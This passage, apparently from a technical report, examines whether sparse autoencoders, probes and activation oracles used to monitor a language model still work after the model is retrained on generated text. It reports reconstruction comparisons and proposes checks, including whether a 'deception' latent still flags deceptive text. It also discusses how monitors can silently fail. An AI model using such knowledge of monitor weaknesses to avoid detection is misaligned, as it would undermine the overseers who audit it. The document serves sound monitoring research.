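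In the residual stream at layer 12, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the reduced model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. But replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss less with the old SAE (from 3.125 to 3.234) than with the new one (from 3.125 to 3.297). An SAE can therefore reconstruct more of the variance while losing more of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

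They also edited the latents for one attribute, such as the country a city is in, and checked whether only that attribute changed in the model's output. The new SAE did better on all three attributes of cities, and the old one did better on all three attributes of Nobel laureates, so it is hard to say that refitting was worth the effort at this site.

The comparison for the MLP layer's output is unreliable. The old SAE explained 63% of the variance and the new one 75%, which appears to be a clearer gap, but the model's reported loss without any SAE was 5.06 in one test and 3.13 in the other. These two losses should be the same if both tests used the same model and texts.

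These results show that the number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether a tool will still work. Removing half of the weights in these layers did little harm to the SAE, because the method removes weights that matter little. Mid-training changes over 90% of the weights and is meant to change the model's behavior. None of these results directly measures the effect of synthetic text.

### Refitting an SAE on other text

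A team that needs to refit a tool has to choose what text to fit it on. In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared three choices for models trained to follow instructions. They fitted one SAE on text from the Pile, joined together and cut into blocks of equal length, a second on instruction data cut up the same way, and a third on the same instruction data with each conversation kept whole. They used about 41 million tokens for each SAE.

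The table shows the mean squared reconstruction error of the classic SAE design at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Special tokens mark where a message begins and ends and whose turn it is.

| Text used to fit the SAE | Error on special tokens | Error on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Instruction data in blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Instruction data, whole conversations | 1.6 | 2.6 |

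The paper's abstract gives the errors on special tokens, as base-2 logarithms, as 5.20, 1.51 and 0.65. The three SAEs are much closer together on ordinary tokens. The choice of text explains only the drop from 5.20 to 1.51. The further drop to 0.65 comes from keeping conversations whole.

Most of the replies in the instruction data were model-written, and one of its five sources was entirely synthetic. But the comparison does not show that generated text is better for fitting SAEs. The Pile contains none of Qwen's chat markers, so the first SAE was fitted without them. Li, Ye and colleagues also tested all three SAEs on conversations held out from their own instruction data, which favours the SAEs fitted to that data. An SAE fitted to chats might do worse than the first one on web pages.

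They also asked GPT-4o to rate how consistent each latent's strongest examples were. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of latents got one of the top two ratings when the SAE was trained on whole conversations, compared with 10.2% for instruction data in blocks and 7.0% for pretraining text. GPT-4o rated 128 latents per SAE, so these percentages correspond to 27, 13 and 9 latents, and the last two counts are too close to tell apart.

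An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and one fitted to general text uses most of them for common patterns. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) instead fitted SAEs to layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical text, 195,000 questions and answers with about 50 million tokens in total. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google fitted to general text. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis.

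Some of the gain may have come from the format, because O'Neill and colleagues put all the questions into one layout, partly so that the SAE would not need latents for differences in structure. The language model was the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the text used for fitting. A gap of this size between two SAE scores is therefore evidence that a model's representation has changed only if both scores come from the same text.

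An SAE fitted to generated text is specialised in a similar way. Fitting it to the model's own output helps because a monitor will mostly process such text when the model is in use. But the model may rarely write about what an auditor is looking for, and the monitor must also process natural text, such as users' messages and retrieved web pages. A mixture of sources is safer, provided that the team scores each source separately. Otherwise, good results on the more common kind of text could hide bad results on the rarer kind.

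### Checking a tool on a new model

A team with a new model can start with CKA as a cheap way to find the layers that changed, if it uses more texts than there are dimensions or a version of the score corrected for small samples. The tool itself then needs testing on natural and generated text, preferably human-written passages and rephrased versions of the same passages, so that the subject matter stays constant. Suppose an SAE fitted to the old model explains these shares of the variance:

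| Model | Human-written text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 74% |
| Control, trained further on human text | 77% | 71% |
| New model, trained further on generated text | 70% | 72% |

Before the model was retrained, the SAE was already 6 points worse on generated text than on human text, because the text it was fitted on didn't cover generated text well. On human text, it is 10 points worse on the new model than on the old one. The control shows that further training of any kind accounts for 3 of those points, and training on generated text accounts for the other 7. A team that tested only on generated text would see a drop of 2 points and might conclude that the old SAE still worked well.

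Outsiders rarely have such a control. They can compare the checkpoints from before and after mid-training, but can only attribute the 10 points to mid-training as a whole. That is enough to decide whether to refit the tool, but not whether to change the training data.

Explained variance measures only one aspect of reconstruction. The team should also count the active latents and measure how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. In the reduced Gemma model, the ranking of the two SAEs depended on the measure used.

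Individual latents need a separate test with two versions. The team first checks whether the latent labelled "deception" on the old model still separates deceptive from honest text on the new one, at the old threshold. It then searches all the latents for the one that best separates them. If only the second version works, the concept has moved to another latent, and the team needs new labels or thresholds more than a new SAE. If neither works but a probe on all the latents does, the information has spread across several latents. An SAE with random directions is a useful baseline, since Korznikov and colleagues found that such an SAE can match a trained one on this kind of test.

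Causal effect needs a separate test, as the database models showed. The team should strengthen or remove the latent, or add the steering vector, then check what the model writes and whether unrelated behaviour changes. Fitting a new probe or steering vector and measuring its angle to the old one is also worthwhile. When one model descends from the other, this comparison detects rotation, which CKA ignores.

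Tools that describe activations in words, such as the activation oracles in the detection tests, could also become inaccurate when the model changes, and the errors might be harder to notice. An SAE's reconstruction error rises when the SAE no longer fits the model, but an oracle can give fluent descriptions that are wrong. To test an oracle after retraining, a team could give the new model passages whose content the team already knows, some written by people and some generated, and count how often the oracle's descriptions are correct.
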